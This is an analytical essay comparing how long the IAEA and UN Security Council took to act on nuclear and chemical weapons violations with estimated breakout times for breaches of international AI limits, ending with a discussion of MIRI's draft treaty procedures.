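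IAEA inspectors visited in June 2008 and found particles of processed uranium. Syria said the destroyed building had been military and had no nuclear purpose, and refused further access. Nobody doubted that the building was Syria's, but the inspectors had to establish what it had been used for after Syria had removed most of the evidence. The IAEA could have demanded a special inspection, as it had in North Korea, but did not.

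On 24 May 2011 the IAEA reported that the building "was very likely a nuclear reactor". On 9 June its Board found Syria in noncompliance and decided in the same resolution to refer it to the Security Council. The vote was 17 to 6, and Russia and China voted against, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*. The Board complained in the resolution (IAEA, 2011) that Syria had refused to have substantive discussions about the site since the 2008 visit.

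The Board acted 1,372 days after the bombing and 1,141 days after the agency received the American intelligence. The UN Secretary-General passed the file to the Council a week later, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 16 June 2011 from the Secretary-General* (2011). Council members discussed it in private in July and adopted nothing. They were also divided over Assad's violent suppression of protests that year, which made agreement on Syria even less likely.

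Several Board members had questioned the grounds for the referral, and Russia argued that a building that no longer existed could not threaten international peace. The objection has some force, because Israel had destroyed the reactor well before the Council could have acted in 2011. It is less clear what would have happened without the bombing. *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe* (Zappei, 2026) reports Grossi's view that the reactor could have produced material for nuclear weapons. If the Board had still needed three years to make its finding, Syria could have run the reactor for most of that time. Inspectors would probably have needed much less time with the building still standing, but only if Syria had let them in.

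The Board closed the case on 9 September 2026, the same day it referred Iran to the Council for the second time. Syria had started to cooperate more than 13 years after its own referral, under a new government, which let inspectors excavate the site and showed them what was left of the programme. The Board's resolution passed by consensus and declared Syria no longer in noncompliance (Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*). Britain told the Board that the outcome proved even the oldest cases could be settled when states cooperate (Farrey (2026), in *Syria*).

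The inspectors also found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal at a site connected to the reactor, including 55 tonnes already made into fuel rods (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). Natural uranium needs extensive processing before it can be used in a bomb, and the rods were of little use without a reactor. But they had remained in Syria, outside any safeguards, for almost 19 years after the air strike.

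## Where do the months go, and when has the Council acted within days?

In most of the nuclear cases, the longest wait came before the Security Council received anything. The table shows the number of days between the five dates for each case. It includes Romania and Libya, which the Board reported only for information, but leaves out the Board's June 1994 report on North Korea, which continued the first case.

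| Case and first evidence | Evidence to finding | Finding to referral | Referral to first resolution | First resolution to sanctions | Longest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 20 May 1991 | 59 | 0 | 28 | Already in force | Before the finding |
| Romania, late April 1992 | About 50 | 0 | None sought | None sought | Before the finding |
| North Korea, summer 1992 | About 270 | 0 | 40 | 4,904 | Resolution to sanctions |
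| North Korea, 22 December 2002 | 52 | 0 | 1,249 | 91 | Referral to resolution |
| Iran, 6 June 2003 | 841 | 133 | 177 | 145 | Before the finding |
| Libya, 19 December 2003 | 82 | 0 | None sought | None sought | Before the finding |
| Syria's reactor, April 2008 | 1,141 | 0 | Unfinished when the Board closed the case after 5,571 | – | Referral to resolution |
| Iran, 2019 | About six years | 454 | Unfinished after 71 (19 November 2026) | – | Before the finding |
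| Ghouta, 21 August 2013 | 26 | – | 11 | None imposed | Before the finding |
| Talmenes, 21 April 2014 | 142 | – | 177 | Unfinished, vetoed after 725 | Resolution to sanctions |
| Ltamenah, 24 March 2017 | 446 | 1,043 | Unfinished | – | Referral to resolution |
| Khan Shaykhun, 4 April 2017 | 86 | – | Unfinished | – | Finding to resolution |

For the four chemical attacks, the count starts on the day of the attack, and the "finding" is the investigators' confirmation that someone had used a chemical weapon. A dash in the referral column means the Council was already dealing with the case, so the next figure is counted from the finding.

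In five of the eight nuclear cases, the longest delay came before the referral. The Council accounted for most of the delay with North Korea and with Syria's reactor, on which it never adopted a resolution. North Korea's 4,904 days are a little misleading because they include the eight-year freeze, when hardly anyone was asking for sanctions.

Averages would mean little with so few cases. The eight nuclear referrals involve six states, and the four chemical attacks took place in one war. The cases also influenced each other, since the same governments were dealing with Iran and North Korea at the same time. The table includes only violations that somebody discovered and an agency or the Council then took up, so it can't show how long a state might go unnoticed. Some of the starting dates are also debatable. Counting Iran's first case from August 2002, when the exile group revealed Natanz,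 would make it about ten months longer.

### Admitted and disputed violations

The Board took less than three months from the first evidence to refer Iraq, Romania, Libya and, in 2003, North Korea. By then Iraq, Romania and Libya had admitted to secret work, and North Korea had openly cut the agency's seals. The other four referrals took between nine months and more than seven years. In those cases the state either disputed what the evidence meant or admitted the activities but denied they had a military purpose.

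Romania's case was the least contentious. In late April 1992 its new government asked the IAEA for a special inspection. It had discovered that scientists under the former communist ruler, Nicolae Ceaușescu, had separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985 without declaring it. According to Findlay, ElBaradei later wrote that the new government had wanted to discredit the old one. Inspectors confirmed the undeclared separation in early May. Blix told the Board on 16 June, and the next day the Board's chair asked him to report the matter to the Council "for information purposes". Although nobody disputed anything, the procedure took about seven weeks, probably because Blix waited for the regular June meeting.

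The Board used the same label for Libya in 2004. The invasion of Iraq had begun a year earlier, so Libya wanted an assurance that no Council member would treat the referral as grounds for an attack. Other governments hoped that mild treatment would encourage states such as Iran to cooperate. The 82 days in the table start with Libya's public announcement, but by then American and British specialists had visited more than ten Libyan sites without telling the IAEA.

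### Why the Board waits

When a state disputes the evidence, much of the early delay happens inside the agency. In the North Korean case, the inspectors' results first differed from the declaration by only 60 grams of nuclear material, and the agency does not formally count anything below 100 grams as a discrepancy. The inspector Olli Heinonen suspected there was more and wanted to tell the Director General, but Findlay reports that the safeguards staff told him only after considerable debate.

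The Director General may then have reasons to hold back. Having an accusation rejected by the Board would damage the agency's credibility, and sometimes the prospect of a report is enough to make a state cooperate, as seems to have happened with Egypt. Heinonen told Findlay that ElBaradei's caution gave guilty states time to fix the problem before the next inspection. A former adviser to ElBaradei remembered this caution as sensible questioning of the staff's conclusions.

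A different problem arises when governments keep the sources of their intelligence secret. They did this in 2011, when they gave the IAEA documents suggesting that Iran had sought foreign help to build a bomb. Iran called the affair political. Patrick Roberts, a political scientist who studied the IAEA's work for two years, argues in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials* (2012) that Iran's ability to question evidence that nobody could examine in public delayed the penalties.

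Carlson writes that the usual standard in international fact-finding is the balance of probabilities, so the Board would have to conclude only that diversion is more likely than not. But the state has a right to reply, and if it offers a reasonable explanation, the agency has to investigate it seriously first, which takes time.

The Board's calendar adds to the delay. The Board usually considers such cases at four regular meetings a year, so waiting for one more report delays a case by about three months. It can call a special meeting, as it did for Iraq in July 1991, for both North Korean findings and for Iran's first referral. The findings on Iran and on Syria's reactor all came at regular meetings. The calendar therefore seems to slow the Board mainly when its members are in no hurry.

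Many governors are also reluctant to refer a case to the Council. They represent governments, which dislike reporting a fellow member, and Findlay adds that the Board may prefer to keep control of the case rather than hand it to an unpredictable body with five vetoes. The agency's staff also have a reason to avoid referrals, which usually bring demands for more inspections and reports, often without more money.

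In 2003 this reluctance led to a dispute over a word. Until then, the Director General and the Board had both called violations "non-compliance". The United States wanted Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, to use the term for Iran, to trigger the referral that the European negotiators opposed. The agency's lawyers told ElBaradei that he could choose his own words, and he wrote "breaches". According to *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (Findlay 2016), the agency's staff did not use "non-compliance" in any later case. The reports contained the same facts, but their wording no longer put pressure on the Board to make a decision.

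Once a case reaches the Council, how quickly it acts depends mostly on how much the five permanent members have already agreed on. They also sit on the Board, so they often negotiate the referral and the Council's response together. All five sponsored the Board's resolution on Iraq, and the Council acted in 28 days. Russia and China opposed the referrals of Syria in 2011 and Iran in 2026, and the Council has adopted no resolution after either.

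### Is the flexibility worth the delay?

Findlay studied all the cases up to 2015 and concluded that none had followed the path set out in the IAEA Statute. He also found that support on the Board had steadily declined. By his count, the finding against Iraq received 31 votes, the first finding against North Korea 28, the 2005 finding against Iran 22 and the 2011 finding against Syria 17. Most of the governors who stopped voting in favour abstained instead of voting against. Findlay blames a split between Western and non-aligned states, but also thinks the cases had become more technical and the evidence more ambiguous.

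The decline has not continued. The finding against Iran in 2025 received 19 votes, and the referral in 2026 received 23. A divided Board can still act because it needs only a simple majority and abstentions don't count. That is why 17 votes out of 35 were enough in Syria's case. Division delays action mainly because the Board tries to reach consensus before voting.

Findlay nevertheless opposes making the procedure automatic. North Korea and South Korea both failed to declare fairly small amounts of nuclear material, but only North Korea's failure was an early sign of a weapons programme. A fixed rule would have treated the two cases alike. Peter Jenkins, a former British governor on the Board, adds that if noncompliance were precisely defined, governors might refuse to report a dangerous case that fell outside the definition.

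I would expect most governments to agree with them, but Goldschmidt thinks the Board has had too much flexibility and wants more automatic referrals.

The record partly supports both sides. Iran's two cases suggest that flexibility is easiest to defend when inspectors can verify that the suspected activity has stopped while the Board decides.

### Decisions within a day

The Council can act much faster than it did in any of these cases. Iraq invaded Kuwait early on 2 August 1990, and the same day the Council adopted Resolution 660, which condemned the invasion and demanded that Iraq withdraw. The vote was 14 to none, with Yemen not taking part. Four days later the Council imposed a near-total trade embargo.

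On 12 September 2001, the day after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1368, which condemned the attacks and recognised the right of self-defence. On 28 September the Council used Chapter VII to order all states to freeze terrorists' assets and make financing terrorism a crime.

Both decisions followed a public event, so nobody had to wait for laboratory results. No permanent member wanted to protect those responsible. In Kuwait there was also no doubt about who was to blame. Resolution 1368 could leave the attackers unnamed because it penalised no particular state. The Council's 2013 resolution on Syria's chemical weapons similarly avoided the question of blame.

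The Council took 1,249 days to adopt a resolution after North Korea was referred to it in 2003, but only five days to impose sanctions after the country's 2006 nuclear test. The test left little to argue about and had embarrassed China, which had publicly urged North Korea not to carry it out. But by then North Korea already had a working device. An event obvious enough to unite the Council may well be the one the treaty was supposed to prevent.

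Disagreement among the permanent members can block Council action even when an event is visible. Videos of the victims at Khan Shaykhun spread worldwide within hours, and Russia vetoed the first draft resolution eight days later.

Speed can also lead to mistakes. On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. The Council condemned the attack the same day in Resolution 1530 and, at Spain's urging, blamed the Basque separatist group ETA, but the bombers were Islamist extremists. The error had few consequences because the resolution imposed no penalty, but a sanctions resolution based on the same guess would have been harder to undo.

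### What the statistics add

*Civil Conflict and Agenda-Setting Speed in the United Nations Security Council* (Binder and Golub, 2020) examines the Council's speed in a much larger set of cases, though these are civil conflicts and not treaty violations. It covers 276 episodes between 1990 and 2016, and counts the days from when each became active, meaning at least 25 deaths a year, to the Council's first formal meeting about it.

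Just under 30 per cent of the episodes ever reached the agenda. The average wait was just over three years, which is an underestimate because the calculation treats conflicts still waiting at the end of the study as if they had reached the agenda then. The Council met on Libya six days after the 2011 uprising became an armed conflict, but took more than ten years to discuss the conflict in Uganda.

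Binder and Golub then estimated how various factors changed the chance that a waiting conflict would reach the agenda at any given moment. If two or more permanent members were allied with the country in conflict, the chance was about 70 per cent lower. If a permanent member bordered the country, the chance was 80 per cent lower. Every 212 civilian deaths in a year raised the chance by about two thirds. When four or more of the ten elected members were allied with the country, the chance roughly tripled.

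The effect of permanent members' ties is striking because those members have no veto at this stage. North Korea fits the pattern, since it borders China and Russia and is allied with China. But these are correlations, and a conflict next to a great power may differ from others in ways the study did not measure.

The effect of disagreement among members is less certain. Binder and Golub found that conflicts reached the agenda more slowly when members' votes in the UN General Assembly differed more. *Selective Attention*, a study of the Council's debates on armed conflicts from 1989 to 2019, found that conflicts in which members had opposing interests were more likely to reach the agenda. The results are compatible because one study measured general political differences and the other measured interests in a particular conflict. A government may want a public meeting because it disagrees with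 another member.

Neither result measures the time from the Council's first meeting to its adoption of a resolution, which is the more important interval in nuclear cases.

### From a vote to an effect

Sanctions can deny a state something it needs, or they can persuade its government to change course. A ban on supplies can start working as soon as customs officers enforce it, but only if the state cannot make the goods itself or buy them elsewhere. After the Council banned sales of enrichment technology to Iran in 2006, the country kept adding centrifuges.

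Persuading a government to comply usually takes longer. The embargo on Iraq in August 1990 was among the harshest the Council has imposed, but Iraq was still in Kuwait 164 days later, when the US-led coalition began its air campaign. In March 1992 the Council banned flights and arms sales to Libya to make it hand over two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya handed them over seven years later, in April 1999. Iran took almost seven years after the first UN sanctions to accept new limits on enrichment, and by then the United States and the European Union had added much tougher sanctions.

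North Korea responded sooner, at least in writing. It agreed to a new freeze in February 2007, 122 days after the Council's first sanctions. But the agreement also promised it fuel, and the talks had begun three years before the sanctions, so the sanctions may be only part of the reason it agreed.

The earlier spent-fuel example allowed 60 days for sanctions to have an effect, which now looks optimistic. If we use North Korea's 122 days instead, the whole response would take 197 days, more than twice the 90 days the state needed to finish its bomb parts.

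## How quickly could a breach of an AI limit become irreversible?

Whether the response times in the treaty cases would be fast enough for AI depends on AI's breakout time. There is no agreed end point for measuring that time, comparable to the finished metal weapon parts the IAEA uses for nuclear material.

Developers train a large AI model by running a very long computation on thousands of specialised chips. This training run produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. While the weights are stored in one known building, a breach can still be reversed, at least in principle, because the state can delete the weights or somebody can cut the power. Once copies have spread to unknown places, these steps no longer reverse the breach. Knowledge, such as a cheaper way to train the same model, is just as hard to take back once it has spread.

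A state could reach the point where a breach is irreversible by five routes: building a new data centre, diverting an existing one to a forbidden run, improving a model it already has, copying or publishing a model's weights, or using AI to speed up the research behind all of these. Each route has its own starting point, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Building a data centre

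Building a new data center is the slowest way to breach a limit and the easiest to see. The research institute Epoch AI follows large American data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements. It records when land clearing starts, when the site first operates, and when it can draw one gigawatt, about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. Sites of this size take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to the property news site GlobeSt (2026).

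Smaller sites can be much quicker. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses the fastest builds in Epoch AI's data as a guide to how much notice a state should have to give before leaving an agreement. The fastest completed build of a frontier data centre took around four months, though that is a single case. The fastest planned build of a gigawatt site would take 12 months on the developer's schedule.

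The dates are approximate. When Epoch AI has no better information, it assumes that a site starts operating 150 days after its roof is completed. The fastest build took less time than that from start to finish, so the method could date an unusually quick site months too late. Epoch AI also works out a site's power from its estimated cooling capacity, and that estimate could be wrong by a factor of two.

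All these sites belong to companies that had no treaty to evade. A government hiding a data centre would have to disguise its power supply and cooling, which would probably slow it down, but it might save time by using an existing factory or military base. Low-resolution satellite images are available about every three days, so a new site of this size would be hard to hide from a state that was looking for one.

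The building is also useless without chips. A Huawei site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, uses the company's own Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that it has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. If both used their chips equally well, a training run that took one month at Colossus 2 would take about 14 months at Horinger.

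The longest proposed breakout time relies on removing the chips altogether. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. They think if governments decommissioned the existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. Their draft still lets the chips remain in monitored data centres so that people can keep using today's AI. They acknowledge the objection that this could make breakout too quick for other states to stop.

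### Diverting chips that already exist

A state that has a large data centre can skip the construction. The time it then needs follows from a short formula. Engineers count the work in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic:

*run time = total FLOP / (number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × utilisation)*

Suppose a state has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second (about the speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip). Chips spend part of the time waiting for data from one another, so assume they reach 40 per cent of their top speed in practice, a share known as utilisation. Together they do 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

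| Size of the run | With 100,000 chips | With 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10^24 FLOP | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10^22 FLOP | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

The middle row shows the threshold above which MIRI's draft would ban training. A state with 100,000 chips could complete a run of that size in less than half a day. With 1,000 chips it would need a month, which gives inspectors some chance of noticing.

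The formula is exact, but it relies on approximate figures. At 30 per cent utilisation, every run in the table would take a third longer, and newer chips would shorten all of them. A large cluster also loses time when chips fail.

Companies' training runs last much longer than these. Epoch AI studied 38 leading language models and found that training time has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It expects the growth to stop at around nine months, because chips and methods improve so quickly that a longer run would produce a worse model than one that started later. Its central estimate is that frontier runs will reach that length in May 2027. On that trend, a typical run at the end of 2026 would last seven or eight months. But a company trains for that long because it wants the best model its chips can produce. A state that wanted only to pass a fixed limit could stop much sooner.

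Two trends shorten the time needed to reach a given capability. The computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Better methods also cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third each year, according to earlier research cited by Scher and colleagues. Epoch AI gives the same central estimate, with a range from a half to a sixth. If both trends continued for a year, and one training run could use the whole of the largest data centre, a run that takes 29 days now would take about three. An agreement would presumably try to stop both trends, but researchers would still know the existing methods.

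The length of the final training run can also make a violation look easier than it is. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that companies use most of their research compute before the final run, to test ideas at small scale, generate training data and train models they never release. If the final run took a third of the compute, the whole project would need 87 days on the 100,000 chips, compared with 29 for the final run alone. How much of the earlier work a violator could skip depends on what it had learned before the agreement and how much small-scale research the agreement still allowed.

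Companies also spend time testing a finished model before releasing it. This delay offers little protection against a violator, which could use the model in secret and never release it.

### Starting from a finished model

A state may already have a model that the agreement allows. Developers can make such a model more capable by training it further, often with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions to a problem and the training strengthens whatever worked. They can also let the model use more compute on each answer, so that it works through a problem for longer.

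Reinforcement learning and reasoning at length both appear to matter a great deal to AI capability. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability, and the best score on it grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before. The acceleration began around April 2024, roughly when companies started to concentrate on these two methods. The timing suggests a connection but does not prove one, since companies were also buying many more chips.

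There is no comparable measurement of how long it takes to turn a permitted model into a forbidden one, but the run-time formula gives a rough estimate. If the further training used a tenth of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run, it would take about three days on the 100,000 chips.

People can use a model more heavily without training it further. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment with GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download. The developers of the Firefox web browser publish the code for security fixes before users receive the update. The researchers used GLM 5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. A rule that counted only the FLOP used in training would not cover such use. Scher and colleagues want to halt training before it produces a dangerous model, partly because governments would otherwise have to control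 how people use the model as well.

### Copying the weights

The fastest way for a breach to become irreversible is for someone to copy the model's weights. Current models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. Two trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up four terabytes. An internet connection can transfer that in 53 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, or in about nine hours at 1 gigabit per second. Someone could also carry the model out of the building on a few hard drives.

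These are minimum times for someone with full access. A company can limit how much data leaves its network, and a thief might copy the weights slowly over several weeks to avoid attention. Deliberately publishing the weights avoids these delays. Once strangers have downloaded a model, no government can be sure of finding every copy, so a breach by publication is irreversible within hours.

Even without theft, advanced capabilities have not stayed private for long. Since January 2026, the best models with public weights have trailed the best private ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI puts the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. These gaps reflect how long other developers take to build an equally good model, not how long it takes to copy one. If an agreement limited only the leading companies, and everyone else carried on as before, a similar model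 could be available for download within months.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The fifth route could shorten all the others. If AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, a state could need fewer researchers and chips, and less time. The relevant period might run from when AI can replace the programmers at a leading company to when it is better than the best human experts at almost everything. A government with AI that capable might be impossible to coerce, if it still controlled the AI.

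In 2026 people disagreed about how far this process had gone. The most detailed evidence is the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the work. A small team spent 11 weeks studying data on the models, computing capacity and staff of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-defined tasks. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that growth in training compute did not explain it.

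The estimated acceleration is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the test scores. Including models from other companies reduced it to 1.4 times. Outsiders cannot check the most important part of the argument, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

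Five days after METR's report, forecasters at the AI Futures Project sharply revised their expectations. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

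They used several methods, most of which extend a recent trend, such as the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated or the productivity gains its employees report. The resulting dates for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher range from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest date comes from the group's own model of AI progress, using only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate.

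The speed of this revision is a reason for caution. As recently as August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had changed little. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4 per cent chance of the acceleration they later inferred from METR's work. They called METR's report the largest single influence on the new forecast, which therefore depends heavily on evidence from one company. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, as an international limit would.

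In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, later than the forecasters expect one. It also warned that research has many bottlenecks, so its overall progress would probably speed up less than the coding and experiments it had measured.

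OpenAI published a second set of figures under the same title in November. In October its AI agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. The results varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded in 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed in 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

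According to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its work, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. But in an interview published a month later, the head of the company called AI's help in building its own successors a major factor in recent gains.

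The researcher Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait. In a November debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. But he also saw about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

Some of this disagreement arises because the sources cover different things. METR studied Anthropic, and Google DeepMind reported on itself, so both could be right. Erdil's median concerns the end of the process, while the companies measured its current speed. Erdil's forecast still gives a one in five chance of such a change within about two years, which is high enough that an enforcement system would have to be ready for it.

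These forecasts give dates rather than durations, so none of them provides a breakout time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites the AI Futures Project's estimates of how long it would take to go from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses top experts in every field. The forecasters' median estimates range from 9 to 18 months. Their high estimates, which they think have a one in ten chance of being exceeded, range from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

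### What anyone has actually observed

| Route | Start | End | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data centre | Land clearing | First operation | 4 months at the fastest, 1 to 3.6 years for gigawatt sites | Observed for finished sites, planned for others |
| Existing data centre | Diversion of 100,000 chips | Finished weights | 7 hours (10^24 FLOP) to 29 days (10^26 FLOP) | Calculated |
| Finished model | Access to a permitted model | Forbidden capability | Perhaps days | Gains observed, time assumed |
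| Copying | Access to the weights | Copies beyond recall | About an hour | Calculated |
| AI research | AI automates coding | AI surpasses top experts | Medians of 9 to 18 months | Forecast |

People have seen data centres built, training runs finished and weights spread across the internet, but nobody has seen the last route reach its end. It is also unclear how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model, which is why Scher and colleagues set their limits low. A run of 10^24 FLOP might finish in seven hours and do no harm, in which case its duration would not show how fast governments have to act.

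A violator would usually combine several routes. A state that built a data centre in four months, trained a model for 29 days and then copied the weights would need about five months. If it already had the data centre, it would need about one month. Already having the chips therefore affects the timeline more than almost anything that happens later, much as already having plutonium does for a state that wants a bomb.

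### A response window that shrinks during a pause

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled how the time available to respond to a breach could change while an agreement is in force. In the model, a leading country and a follower agree to pause the development of more capable AI for 36 months, but both keep installing chips. If the follower secretly resumes development, the response window is the time the leader has to discover this and restart its own programme before the follower catches up.

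The follower progresses in two ways, through its own research and through ideas that reach it from the leader. In the model, its speed is

*own research + diffusion rate × remaining gap*

Diffusion helps most when the follower is far behind, and fades as it gets closer. Catching up therefore takes longer than the size of the lead suggests. If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, the catch-up time would be

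*T = ln(1 + u) / diffusion rate*

where *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the start. With six months between the countries and a *u* of 3.9, catching up takes about 12 months, twice the lead.

The full model adds growing compute and AI that helps with research. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times as much research compute makes research twice as fast. A country's potential research speed therefore doubles every year, even during a pause. The longer the pause lasts, the less time a cheater would need to make the same progress.

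| Months into the pause | Response window | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Would both countries still pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

The window more than halves in two years, but an inspector who compared only the two countries' best models would see no change.

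The window is much shorter if the follower has as much compute as the leader. Gan considers such a follower, still six months behind but relying entirely on its own research. After *d* months of the pause it would catch up in

*T = 12 × log2(1 + 0.293 × 2^(−d/12))*

months. (The 0.293 represents the six-month lag.) This gives 4.4 months at the start, 2.4 after one year and 1.2 after two. The first figure is less than six months because the follower has more compute than the leader had when it covered the same ground.

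A shorter window calls for more monitoring. Gan measures monitoring by the average number of times per month, *m*, that it would expose a secret programme. If the window lasts *w* months, the chance of catching a violator in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A country complies if that chance is high enough to make cheating a bad bet, which requires

*m ≥ 0.383 / w*

The 0.383 measures how tempting cheating is, given the values Gan assigns to each outcome. Halving the window doubles the monitoring needed, so the 4.4-month window requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring as the 12-month one.

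Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. In the main example, the most they will pay for is monitoring that produces 0.056 findings per month, which is enough only while the window is longer than 6.9 months. The window falls below that after 18.9 months, and the agreement is then no longer worth its cost. Between countries with equal compute, the window is 4.4 months at the start, which is already too short, so they would never agree unless monitoring became cheaper.

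This standard is meant to deter violations. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would have a 68 per cent chance of getting away with it. To reduce that to 10 per cent at the start of the pause, the two countries would need 0.19 findings per month, more than three times as many as they are willing to pay for. If a single successful breakout would be a catastrophe, the model's minimum is much too low.

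### Which assumptions drive the result

According to Gan, the cost of monitoring and the growth of compute affect the 18.9-month date most. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last at least 31.8 months. By then, the planned end of the pause would be too close for a cheater to catch up before it. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never start. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would last 10.9 months.

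A slow response has a similar effect, because each month that the leader needs to restart its programme shortens the window by a month. A delay of one month brings the date forward to month 14.8, and a delay of two months brings it forward to month 10.9. Doubling the time that AI takes to get from automated coding to surpassing all experts moves the date only to month 19.1.

Other inputs are guesses. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values for survival and for strategic control, although both affect how tempting it is to cheat. The initial 12-month window is the AI Futures Project's judgement, and Gan chose the diffusion rate to match that window. In the fitted model, diffusion provides 81 per cent of the follower's early progress, but nobody has measured this share in a real country.

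The assumed lag of six months is plausible for the United States and China. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The assumed growth in compute is also close to the seven-month doubling time for the largest data centre, though one site may not represent a whole country.

If a race is more dangerous, the agreement can fail early in the pause. The main example assumes a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but the scenario that Gan uses for the rest of the model assumes 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, if the leading country discovered cheating early in the pause, it would do better to keep waiting than to join a race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible at month 6.1. The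 agreement works only from then until month 10.4.

The window also differs from the time to an irreversible outcome. It closes when the follower passes the leader's paused models, which is decisive only if the follower can do lasting damage with a temporary lead. In Gan's main scenario, a leader that noticed nothing for the full 36 months would lose its lead but, after restarting, would still be the first to reach AI that surpasses all experts.

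Finally, the window in the model shrinks because both countries are assumed to keep adding chips, which depends on the agreement as much as on technology. If the agreement also froze each country's stock of compute, and inspectors could verify this, the modeled window would stay at its initial length.

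## Could a referral arrive before an AI breakout was complete?

No agency has reported a state to the Security Council for breaking an AI limit, so the procedure for doing so exists only in proposals. The most detailed proposal is the agreement Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI in November 2025.

### How a referral would run under MIRI's draft

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Governments must report any run above 10^22 FLOP in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing. Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100s must be in a declared, monitored facility.

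A government that suspects a violation notifies the accused state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation, and Scher and colleagues think even five may be too long. If the complainant is not satisfied, it can turn to the agreement's own Executive Council, which can order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The accused state must open the site within 24 hours. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that members take direct action.

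The draft does not require anyone to refer the case to the UN. In their notes on the dispute procedure, Scher and colleagues say only that the Executive Council's recommendations "may be similarly escalated" to the General Assembly and the Security Council, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The article on direct action also lists an appeal to the Security Council among the steps states should normally try first, but neither passage sets a deadline.

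At first the Executive Council would have only two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree to every decision. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory or a finding against itself. Another version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, has a 15-member council that decides by majority. The five permanent members of the Security Council have seats on it but no veto.

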